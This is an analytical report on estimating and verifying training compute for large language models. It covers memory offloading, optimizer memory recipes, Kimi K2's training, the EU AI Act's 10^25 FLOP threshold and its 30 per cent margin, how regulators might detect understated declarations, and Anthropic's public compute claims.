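The weights cross the link to the GPU three times in every step: for the forward pass, for the recomputation and for the backward pass. For 70 billion parameters that is 420 GB, plus 140 GB of gradients in the other direction. This traffic is the same for any number of tokens, so a large batch can hide it. In the forward pass, a layer with p parameters takes 2p/B seconds to arrive over a link that carries B bytes per second. Processing N tokens at S FLOP/s takes 2pN/S seconds. The GPU doesn't have to wait if:

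N ≥ S / B

The required batch size does not depend on the size of the layer, because transfer time and computing time both grow in proportion to it. Yuan and colleagues give about 26 GB per second as the practical rate of a common server link. At that rate and 250 trillion FLOP/s, a batch needs roughly 10,000 tokens for the computation to last as long as the transfer. One of their tests used 163,000. Overlapping the two relies on a second buffer, and the speed fell by 31 per cent when they removed it.

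GPU memory now limits the size of each layer, but the amount needed barely depends on the size of the whole model. Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 layers to 180, which raised its parameter count from 7.6 to 43 billion, and the memory allocated on the GPU stayed at 3.83 GB. When they instead made the layers five times as wide, the allocation rose to 54 GB. Activations take additional memory and can fill most of the chip's memory if the batch is large.

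### Twelve bytes per parameter

Yuan and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter: two for the weights, two for the gradients and eight for Adam's moments. This count leaves out the 32-bit master copy of the weights, although the paper's title includes "full precision". The omission matters for the headline result, which is training a 120-billion-parameter model on one H200, a Hopper-generation chip with 141 GB of memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, the model needs 1.44 TB, which fits in the server's 1.5 TB of host memory. Including the master copy raises the count to 16 bytes, and the same host memory would then hold the states of at most 94 billion parameters.

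The measured memory is usually lower still. The 43-billion-parameter model used 418 GB of host memory, or 9.7 bytes per parameter. That is roughly the size of the weights and moments alone, which would make sense if the CPU discards gradients after using them. Five of the six tests on workstation and consumer chips used only 7 to 8 bytes per parameter, while the sixth, with a 3-billion-parameter model, used more than 12. Seven or eight bytes are too few for 16-bit weights and two 32-bit moments, so the paper's memory figures probably don't all count the same things.

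Yuan and colleagues tested accuracy by fine-tuning models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Accuracy matched that of other systems to within about 0.2 percentage points. But fine-tuning is short, so the test doesn't show that the master copy is unnecessary in a run over trillions of tokens.

### Seventy-five years on one chip

Most of the speed measurements come from a GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU (96 GB of memory) and a CPU (480 GB). MegaTrain reached 284 trillion FLOP/s with a 7-billion-parameter model, 264 trillion with 14 billion and just over 250 trillion with 32 billion. At 14 billion parameters, it was 1.84 times as fast as ZeRO's third stage with offloading. The project's code page, *MegaTrain*, lists a similar speed of 259 trillion FLOP/s for a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100.

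On an A100, MegaTrain reached 128 trillion FLOP/s with the smallest model and 114 trillion with the 32-billion-parameter one, or 41 and 37 per cent of the chip's peak. Both are higher than BLOOM's implied utilisation of 32 per cent on the same type of chip. Yuan and colleagues' formula for their long-text tests leaves out recomputation, so their speeds are close to those needed for a 6PD estimate.

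The table shows how long one chip would take to pre-train various models at 250 trillion FLOP/s. That speed is generous for the larger models, since it had already dropped to 227 trillion FLOP/s at 180 layers. Models above about 120 billion parameters would also need more host memory than the H200 server had.

| Training run | FLOP | One chip | Chips to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, 640 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | 16 years | 64 |
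| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 | 75 years | 303 |
| A run at the EU's threshold | 10^25 | 1,270 years | 5,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4,800 years | 19,500 |

Offloading reduces the minimum number of chips needed for memory to one, but it doesn't change the last column, which depends on the number of operations, the speed of the chips and the deadline. Only small models are practical to pre-train this way. One GH200 would need about eight months to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens.

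A checker therefore can't reject a declaration just because the chips have too little memory to hold the model. Under the standard recipe, eight 80 GB chips could not hold a 70-billion-parameter model. With offloading they can, but at MegaTrain's speed they would take more than nine years to train it on 1.4 trillion tokens. If a developer declares eight chips and a two-month run, the checker can still show that the claim is impossible by calculating the implied utilisation. If the declaration gives no duration, the checker can't calculate utilisation and has nothing else to test.

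The lower bound on compute that a checker can derive from memory also shrinks. For the 53-day example run on A100s, it falls from 8 × 10^21 FLOP with 14 chips to less than 6 × 10^20 FLOP with one chip, which is about a thousandth of what the run requires.

Yuan and colleagues designed MegaTrain for fine-tuning, which needs far less arithmetic. Their training set had about 276,500 mathematics problems. Even if each problem filled 1,024 tokens, the maximum length in the project's example settings, one pass through the set with the 14-billion-parameter model would take about 25 hours. Yuan and colleagues name host memory as the main limit on model size. They leave the use of several GPUs to later work, so MegaTrain as published can't train one model on 5,100 chips. ZeRO-Offload does work across chips, and Ren and colleagues found that its speed rose nearly in proportion to the number of chips,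 up to 128.

### Kimi K2: offloading in a large production run

Offloading is also useful to companies with large clusters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a training run that used it in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). The model is a mixture of experts similar to DeepSeek-V3, with 1.04 trillion total parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, using servers that each had eight H800s and 2 TB of host memory.

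Moonshot replaced Adam with a version of Muon. Adam scales each parameter's update by that parameter's own second moment, so it has to store a second moment for every parameter. Muon keeps only the first moment, which saves four bytes per parameter if the moments are 32-bit. It transforms the matrix of first moments for each weight matrix so that the update has similar strength in every direction. Moonshot's stated reason for choosing Muon was that the model learns more from the same number of tokens, not that Muon needs less memory.

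The 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradients take about 6 TB, which Moonshot spread over groups of 256 chips. If the master copy and the single moment are both 32-bit, they add 8.3 TB. The total is then 14 bytes per parameter, or 14.6 TB, which requires at least 182 chips. With Adam, the minimum would have been 234 chips.

Moonshot wanted the same layout to work on any multiple of 32 servers, with about 30 GB of model states on each chip. On a large cluster, ZeRO's first stage leaves each chip with a small share of the optimizer values. On 32 servers, a full set of 32-bit optimizer values would bring the model states to 57 GB per chip, but Moonshot could move some of those values to host memory. Moonshot rejected the pipeline schedule DeepSeek used for V3 because it doubles the memory for weights and gradients.

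The activations did not fit in the memory left on each chip. Moonshot recomputed those that take up a lot of space but need little arithmetic to recompute, and stored some others in 8-bit form. It moved the remaining activations to host memory during the forward pass and fetched them back for the backward pass, while the chips continued computing. *Kimi K2.5*, a page of notes on the successor model, quotes Moonshot as saying that it used the same arrangement for that model.

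### What K2's hardware description leaves open

Moonshot gives the type of chip and the size of a server in the cluster, but not the total number of chips or the chip-hours. An outsider can still calculate 6PD with the active parameters, which gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than for DeepSeek-V3. K2 has half as many attention heads as V3, so if the heads are the same size, attention probably adds about 8 per cent to this total.

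At 30 to 50 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak, this amount of compute takes 1.7 to 2.8 million chip-hours. The smallest group, 256 chips, would have needed 9 to 15 months, and 2,048 chips would have needed 35 to 58 days. The estimate looks reasonable next to DeepSeek's declared 2.66 million pre-training hours for V3. But it is calculated from Moonshot's own token count, so it can't be used to check that count.

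The 30 GB used per chip isn't enough to determine the size of the cluster. Weights and gradients take about 24 GB, which leaves 6 GB for optimizer values. Storing all 8.3 TB of optimizer values on the chips, at 6 GB each, would take about 1,500 chips. But 256 chips could also use 30 GB each if some of the optimizer values were in host memory.

To reach 10^25 FLOP, K2 would have needed 51 trillion tokens instead of 15.5 trillion. On 2,048 chips, the run would have lasted between four and just over six months. The servers, the groups of 256 and the memory in use on each chip would have been the same. The published details give no reason to think that Moonshot did this, but an outsider couldn't rule it out from those details alone. They would also need the chip-hours from a source other than Moonshot.

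### Bytes per parameter under different recipes

Many figures are possible besides K2's 14 bytes and MegaTrain's 12, and some developers use more than the standard 16. In *Arctic Long Sequence Training*, Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2025) count 18 because they keep gradients in 32-bit numbers, as BigScience and Meta did.

Most of the possible savings come from the two moments, which take up half of the standard 16 bytes. *Gefen* (2026), a paper on a new optimizer, describes how an 8-bit version of Adam stores them. This version divides the values into blocks of 2,048, records the largest value in each block and stores every other value as an 8-bit fraction of it. The two moments then need two bytes instead of eight. A later 4-bit version needs one byte, and 16-bit moments need four. *M+Adam* (2026), a paper on low-precision training, puts Adam's total with 16-bit moments at 10 bytes,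 but it doesn't count a separate working copy of the weights, which would bring the total to 12.

Factored optimizers save memory by not storing a second moment for every parameter. The best known, Adafactor, keeps one statistic for each row of a weight matrix and one for each column, and estimates the individual values from them. *NOVAK* (2026) explains that the memory for an n × m matrix therefore grows with n + m instead of n × m. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million entries but only 16,384 row and column statistics, so storing the second moment takes almost no memory.

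*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combines several ways to save memory. Training usually stores each weight in both 16 and 32 bits, although the 16-bit copy adds no information to the 32-bit one. *FlashOptim* instead stores the 16-bit weight and an 8-bit correction, which takes 3 bytes rather than 6. With 8-bit moments and 16-bit gradients, Adam then needs 7 bytes per parameter, or 5 if the optimizer updates each layer during the backward pass and discards the gradient immediately. The tests, which included language-model pre-training and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, found no measurable loss of quality.

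The table applies these recipes to a model with 70 billion parameters and chips with 80 GB of memory. Every total includes the working weights but leaves out the small scaling factors that compressed formats need.

| Recipe | Bytes per parameter on the chips | Minimum chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 32-bit gradients | 18 | 16 | Bekman and colleagues |
| Adam, standard recipe | 16 | 14 | Ren and colleagues |
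| Muon, 32-bit gradients | 14 | 13 | *Kimi K2*, assuming a 32-bit master copy and moment |
| Muon, 16-bit gradients | 12 | 11 | The same, with smaller gradients |
| Adam without a master copy | 12 | 11 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Adam, 16-bit moments | 12 | 11 | *M+Adam*, plus working weights |
| Factored second moment, first moment kept | 12 | 11 | *NOVAK* |
| Adam, 8-bit moments | 10 | 9 | Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues |
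| Adam, 4-bit moments | 9 | 8 | *Gefen* |
| FlashOptim's Adam | 7 | 7 | Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues |
| The same, discarding gradients at once | 5 | 5 | Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues |
| ZeRO-Offload | 2 | 2 | Ren and colleagues |
| MegaTrain | One or two layers at a time | 1 | Yuan and colleagues |

For the same model, the minimum is 5 to 16 chips if all the states stay on the accelerators, and one or two with offloading. Four different recipes use 12 bytes per parameter, so the total alone does not identify the method. The standard 16 bytes can also come from different combinations. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reach it by counting 32-bit gradients and no separate 16-bit weights.

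The large runs with published details are near the top of the table. BLOOM and Llama 3.1 405B probably took 18 bytes per parameter, K2 about 14 and DeepSeek-V3 13 or 14. Large runs often add up gradients over several small batches before each update, and Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues note that this rules out discarding the gradients immediately. A developer who claims to have trained a large model with 5 bytes per parameter may be telling the truth, but a checker would have good reason to ask for a full checkpoint. FlashOptim's checkpoints take 5 bytes per parameter and BLOOM's take 14, so the checkpoint's size would show which recipe the developer used.

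### Counting host memory as well

Mehta's formulas assign zero GPU memory to an offloaded state, which he defines as one stored in CPU memory or on a solid-state drive. Because offloaded bytes still take up space, a checker can replace the accelerators' memory in the inequality with all the memory in the system. The H200 server that ran MegaTrain had 1.64 TB in total. Even at 5 bytes per parameter, that is enough for at most 328 billion parameters, so training Llama 3.1 405B on it would have required drives too.

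This restores a minimum, but a lower one. One of Moonshot's servers has 640 GB of memory on its chips and 2 TB of host memory, so K2's 14.6 TB of model states would fit in six servers with 48 chips, instead of the 182 chips needed without offloading. It is also hard to infer the size of the model from host memory, because activations can fill it too. Bekman and colleagues calculate that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a text of 3 million tokens with 32 GPUs requires 915 GiB of host memory per server for saved activations alone. Across the four servers, that is about three times the size of the model states.

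Host memory is also cheaper than GPU memory. Yuan and colleagues write that it costs about a tenth as much per byte, although the prices in their own table imply 25 to 60 per cent ($5 to $12 per GB, against about $20). At those prices, the 840 GB that MegaTrain needs for a 70-billion-parameter model costs between $4,200 and $10,100. The developer saves more by not having to buy accelerators just for their memory.

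Host memory would also be harder to track than AI chips. Proposals such as those of Sastry and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart focus on AI chips, which are specialised and come from few suppliers, whereas servers of every kind use ordinary memory. A developer may not even need to buy more. Moonshot's smallest group, of 32 servers, has 64 TB of host memory, three times as much as its 256 chips have on board.

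Drives weaken the minimum further. Yuan and colleagues price them at about ten cents per GB, or $84 for the same 840 GB, and suggest that a version of MegaTrain using drives could let ordinary systems train models with a trillion parameters. But the speed measured so far is low. In their tests, Ratel, an earlier system for fine-tuning large models on a single GPU, reached at most 11 trillion FLOP/s, and they suspect that the drives held it back. At that speed, the 70-billion-parameter run would take about 1,700 years instead of 75.

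## The EU's 10^25 threshold and its 30 per cent margin

Offloading and compact number formats reduce the number of chips a developer needs but not the number of operations, which is the measure used in the EU's AI Act. A developer near the threshold has to decide which operations to count and how accurate the count must be. The European Commission's rules allow considerable discretion on both.

### What the Act requires

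The duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, usually the company that developed it and makes it available in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

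Under Article 51, models with systemic risk are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to this group, but the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before the main training run starts and, if the estimate is below 10^25, to keep monitoring the total. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and the duties for systemic-risk models continue to apply while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission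 can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the provider.

Article 53 applies to all GPAI models and requires technical documentation, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask to see. According to a study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the model's compute, training time, design, and known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt under certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption is circular for an open model near the threshold, because the provider needs a reliable compute figure to know whether it has to document one.

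Outsiders do not normally see what a provider declares. Providers submit notifications through a confidential platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's summary page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025 and listed no revision as of 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on GPAI models, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new version. The update's list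 of the main changes in the July 2026 amendments to the Act does not include the compute threshold.

The threshold may change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

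### Which operations count

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. As a general rule, the Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and exclude.

| Work | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
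| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model that this model learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
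| Recomputation of activations to save memory | No |

This list applies to the 10^25 test. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer can therefore have two correct figures for the same model, and a published number is ambiguous unless the developer says which figure it is.

Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can make the biggest difference. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, where the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Producing a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2P operations. If the model that generates the data is the same size as the one that trains on it, each token the developer keeps takes 20P operations to produce and 6P to train on, so the 6PD formula captures less than a quarter of the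 compute.

More generally, suppose that a share f of the training tokens is synthetic and that the developer generates k tokens for each one it keeps. The total is then:

C ≈ 6PD × (1 + fk/3)

With k = 10, a synthetic share of 9 per cent makes the true total 30 per cent higher than 6PD. Neither f nor k is visible in the released weights.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, a ratio of 540 to 1. They would count the self-play because the positions it produced were of little use for training any other program. They would have preferred to exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse, partly because an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it, but they acknowledge that the Act's recitals include synthetic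 data generation in the compute to be counted.

Erben and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about how to count compute for models assembled from existing ones. If a developer combines ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission's rule gives 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 2 × 10^24. Estimates for the same model could therefore differ by a factor of ten even if everyone agrees on the measurements.

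Some exclusions allow a developer to lower its total without doing less work. A developer that publishes its synthetic data no longer has to count the operations that produced it. If a developer trains a large model and then trains a smaller one to imitate it, the large model's training does not count towards the smaller one's total. The Commission has practical reasons for both rules. It says, for example, that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. But Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition will encourage designs that comply on paper while avoiding the rule's purpose.

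Counting every precision equally is simple for 8-bit and 16-bit training but less so for models that use one-bit weights. For these, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6PD could fall to as little as 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by the roughly 38-fold energy saving that the developers of one such design reported. That is a weak basis, because using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations.

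### What the 30 per cent applies to

Providers may use the hardware-based method, the architecture-based method or any other, as long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission says it allows this margin because compute is hard to estimate precisely, for instance before training is complete. Once a run has finished, 30 per cent is generous for a developer that has its own logs and knows exactly how many tokens it used.

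A single counting error can easily exceed the 30 per cent margin. Hardware counters include recomputed operations, which should be excluded, and under full recomputation this overstates a run's compute by a third. The 6PD estimate would be too low by the same amount if a model of the same size generated all the training data and the developer discarded none of it.

Long texts can have a similar effect. The Commission accepts 6PD for dense transformers that are large relative to the length of their texts, because the formula leaves out attention. To test this, the guidelines compare the number of parameters with one twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. Almost any model passes, since a text of 128,000 tokens requires only about 10,700 parameters. The comparison was probably meant to use the model's width, h, instead of its number of parameters.

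A standard transformer has about 12h² parameters per layer, so training takes about 72h² operations per token in each layer. For a text of s tokens, the necessary attention comparisons add about 6sh. Dividing the second figure by the first gives:

Attention relative to 6PD ≈ s / (12h)

For Llama 3.1 405B, with training texts of 8,192 tokens and a width of 16,384, this gives 4 per cent. Erben and colleagues calculate that attention and the later training on longer texts together raise that model's total from 3.8 to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, an increase well within the 30 per cent margin. A model with a width of 4,096 would exceed 30 per cent if its training texts were longer than about 14,700 tokens.

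### A declaration of 8 × 10^24 FLOP

If a developer estimates its compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP with a margin of 30 per cent, the true value could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The model could therefore be on either side of the threshold even though the developer has followed the guidelines. The same is true of any estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP.

Most of the range for an estimate of 8 × 10^24 is below the threshold. If every value in the range were equally likely, the chance of being above the threshold would be about 8 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24. The guidelines tell a provider to notify if the estimated value meets the threshold, and otherwise to keep monitoring. They also say that a provider may need to notify before training is complete if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold,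 but they don't give a percentage for "reasonably likely".

The 6PD estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 9.7 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Under the Commission's rules, the total should also include the compute used to generate any non-public synthetic data and the work that 6PD leaves out. The additional prediction layer alone could bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25, just above the threshold. DeepSeek would not have to count the training of the specialist models that V4-Pro later learned to imitate. It is less clear whether it should count training steps it discarded when it returned to earlier checkpoints. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experimental branches, which suggests leaving out these steps too, but the chips did carry them out.

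For a developer this close to the threshold, notifying is probably safer. If the model turns out to have crossed it, the developer's duties date from when it did, and the developer may be fined for not notifying. A developer that notifies can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission says it will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. By 2026 the developer of a model at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would have had a reasonable case, since Llama 3.1 405B had used almost four times as much compute two years earlier.

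### Model H

The Commission's annex uses eight unnamed models, labelled A to H, to show how to apply the two methods and to justify the 10^23 criterion. It estimates the training compute of six models with 6PD and of the other two, B and H, from chip-hours. Model H is a language model with one billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100 chip-hours. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

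This figure looks wrong even if you don't know which model it describes. By the 6PD formula, a model with one billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. The largest token count among the other examples is 36 trillion. With that many tokens, Model H's 6PD would be 2.2 × 10^23 and its utilisation would be 16 per cent.

Model H is probably Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, judging by its size, chip type and chip-hours, though the Commission doesn't name it. Assuming 1.23 billion parameters (P) and 9 trillion training tokens (D), 6PD is 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the Commission's figure. That estimate implies a utilisation of 5 per cent.

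The model's size may partly explain the low utilisation. Small models are harder to train efficiently on large clusters, and Llama 3.1 8B had an implied utilisation of only 14 per cent. The hours may also include work besides the main training run, such as fine-tuning or restarts.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger teacher, could explain much of the rest. The teacher has to run a forward pass on the text that the small model trains on. If a teacher with 8 billion parameters processed all 9 trillion tokens, the forward passes would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as training the small model. That would bring the total to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the utilisation to 16 per cent, close to that of Llama 3.1 8B.

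The Commission excludes the teacher's training from the count but doesn't say explicitly whether to include these forward passes. Erben and colleagues would include them, and the Commission's general rule supports this, since the passes contribute to the small model's capabilities. If they are included, 6PD underestimates such a model's training compute by a factor of three, and the hardware-based estimate at 50 per cent utilisation overestimates it by a factor of three.

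Model H is clearly above the 10^23 FLOP criterion for a general-purpose model at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but below it at 6.6 × 10^22. Assuming any utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent, the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical, would not have put the estimate below the criterion. The criterion does not depend on this one example, because six of the other seven models come out at or above 10^23. But the Commission's own demonstration of the hardware-based method appears to fall far outside its 30 per cent margin, and other estimates that assume a utilisation for a small model could do the same.

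### A tenfold alarm for a 30 per cent margin

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report two estimates, one from each method, and that the regulator compare them. They write that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also ask for the inputs behind each estimate, or calculate its own estimate from the energy used in training.

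They concede that a comparison can't detect fabricated inputs. To check the inputs directly, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware. The energy figure doesn't help if the developer calculated it from the declared chip-hours, as BigScience and Meta seem to have done. Data from cloud companies would be more independent.

The study also suggests looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. DeepSeek-V3 would have stood out on this test, but Epoch AI attributed its performance to better algorithms, not under-reporting. The test may help regulators choose which declarations to examine, but it provides little evidence of whether one is false.

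The Commission did not adopt the recommendation to require both estimates. A provider can choose one method and describe it, so the AI Office may have no second estimate for comparison until it asks for more information.

Even with both estimates, an alarm triggered by a tenfold gap is far too loose for this threshold. Suppose Meta had reported its chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B accurately but claimed to have trained on 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. Its architecture-based estimate would have been just under 10^25 FLOP. Its hardware-based estimate, using its true average utilisation, would have been about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap would be less than fourfold, so the alarm would not be triggered even though the model is well over the threshold.

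The 30 per cent margin itself implies a much lower alarm level. If the true value must lie within 30 per cent of each estimate, an estimate can be as low as the true value divided by 1.3 or as high as the true value divided by 0.7. Two acceptable estimates of the same run can therefore differ by a factor of at most:

1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86

If both count the same work, any larger gap means that at least one of them is outside the margin, but it doesn't show that anyone was dishonest.

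The documented runs give some idea of how often honest developers would set off such an alarm. If a checker assumes 40 per cent utilisation for each run, the hardware-based estimate is about 1.16 times 6PD for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 (using the 16-bit peak), 1.26 times for BLOOM, 1.6 times for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.9 times for Llama 3.1 8B. It is 7.9 times 6PD for Model H, if that model is Llama 3.2 1B. The table compares three alarm levels. Its last column applies if the hardware-based estimate is accurate and the developer understates only the tokens.

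| Alarm level | Documented runs that would set it off | Largest run that could pass as 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Model H | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 1.86 | Llama 3.1 8B, Model H | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 10 | None | 9.9 × 10^25 |

Six runs are a small sample, but no level in the table catches modest understatement without also flagging honest developers. A tenfold level raises no false alarms, even for Model H at the Commission's 50 per cent, where the gap is about 9.8, but it would let a developer hide a run of almost 10^26 FLOP. At 1.86, the developers of two of the six models would have to explain the gap. Both models are small and far below 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator that checked only models close to the threshold would raise fewer false alarms.

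It is therefore sensible to ask questions when the gap reaches about twofold, and the quality of the answers would be better evidence than the size of the gap. Erben and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that the inputs be requested for further checks. Their tenfold level is useful only for detecting gross errors.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The corrective steps can include withdrawing a model from the market, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

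When a compute figure is disputed, the AI Office's most useful power is the request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request can cover the required documentation and any further information needed to show compliance. The AI Office could ask for the figures that Erben and colleagues want in a notification: the number and type of chips in each phase, the utilisation, the number formats, the training time, the architecture and the dataset size. A provider can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, so fabricating inputs becomes riskier, though no easier to detect.

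The powers the Commission lists for GPAI models do not include inspecting a data centre. Mondaq describes inspections of premises, but for AI systems that fall under the AI Office's exclusive competence, such as a product built by the same company as the underlying model.

Comparing estimates would not reveal a false declaration whose figures all agree, but an employee or contractor who has seen the real token count or chip-hours could expose it. Erben and colleagues recommended protected channels for whistleblowers, and the AI Office now has one. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and others professionally connected to a provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

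The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 29 August according to Mondaq and on 24 August according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and asked about those summaries and copyright. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said they concerned safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not imply a breach.

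None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. One may still have been asked, because the documentation that Article 53 requires includes the compute figure, and Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. But no publicly known request has challenged a provider's compute estimate.

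## Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP

A provider that notifies the European Commission has to give a compute figure and explain its method, but a company that makes a public claim about its training compute doesn't have to do either. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the company's Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. He said these included models at the forefront of AI capability, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

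The sourcing is weak. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a news item from the Chinese technology site IT之家, paraphrases the statement without giving the total training compute for any model or explaining what McCandlish counted as training. The same site's report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* attributes the claim, on the same day, to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and another co-founder. That makes it more likely that Anthropic stands by the claim, but two executives of one company are not independent sources.

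The word "most" is also ambiguous. Kaplan's figures list four Claude lines, from smallest to largest: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. If "most" refers to the number of releases, the claim could be true even if every Fable model used more than 10^26 FLOP.

### Thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers of such models must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

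The California Assembly's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) records that legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, in part by excluding models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore need no transparency report under SB 53, however capable it was. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 used the same threshold. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI.

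McCandlish said that Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a threshold ten times lower. It recommends covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company later circulated a draft federal bill, which a spokesperson said represented the framework's proposals.

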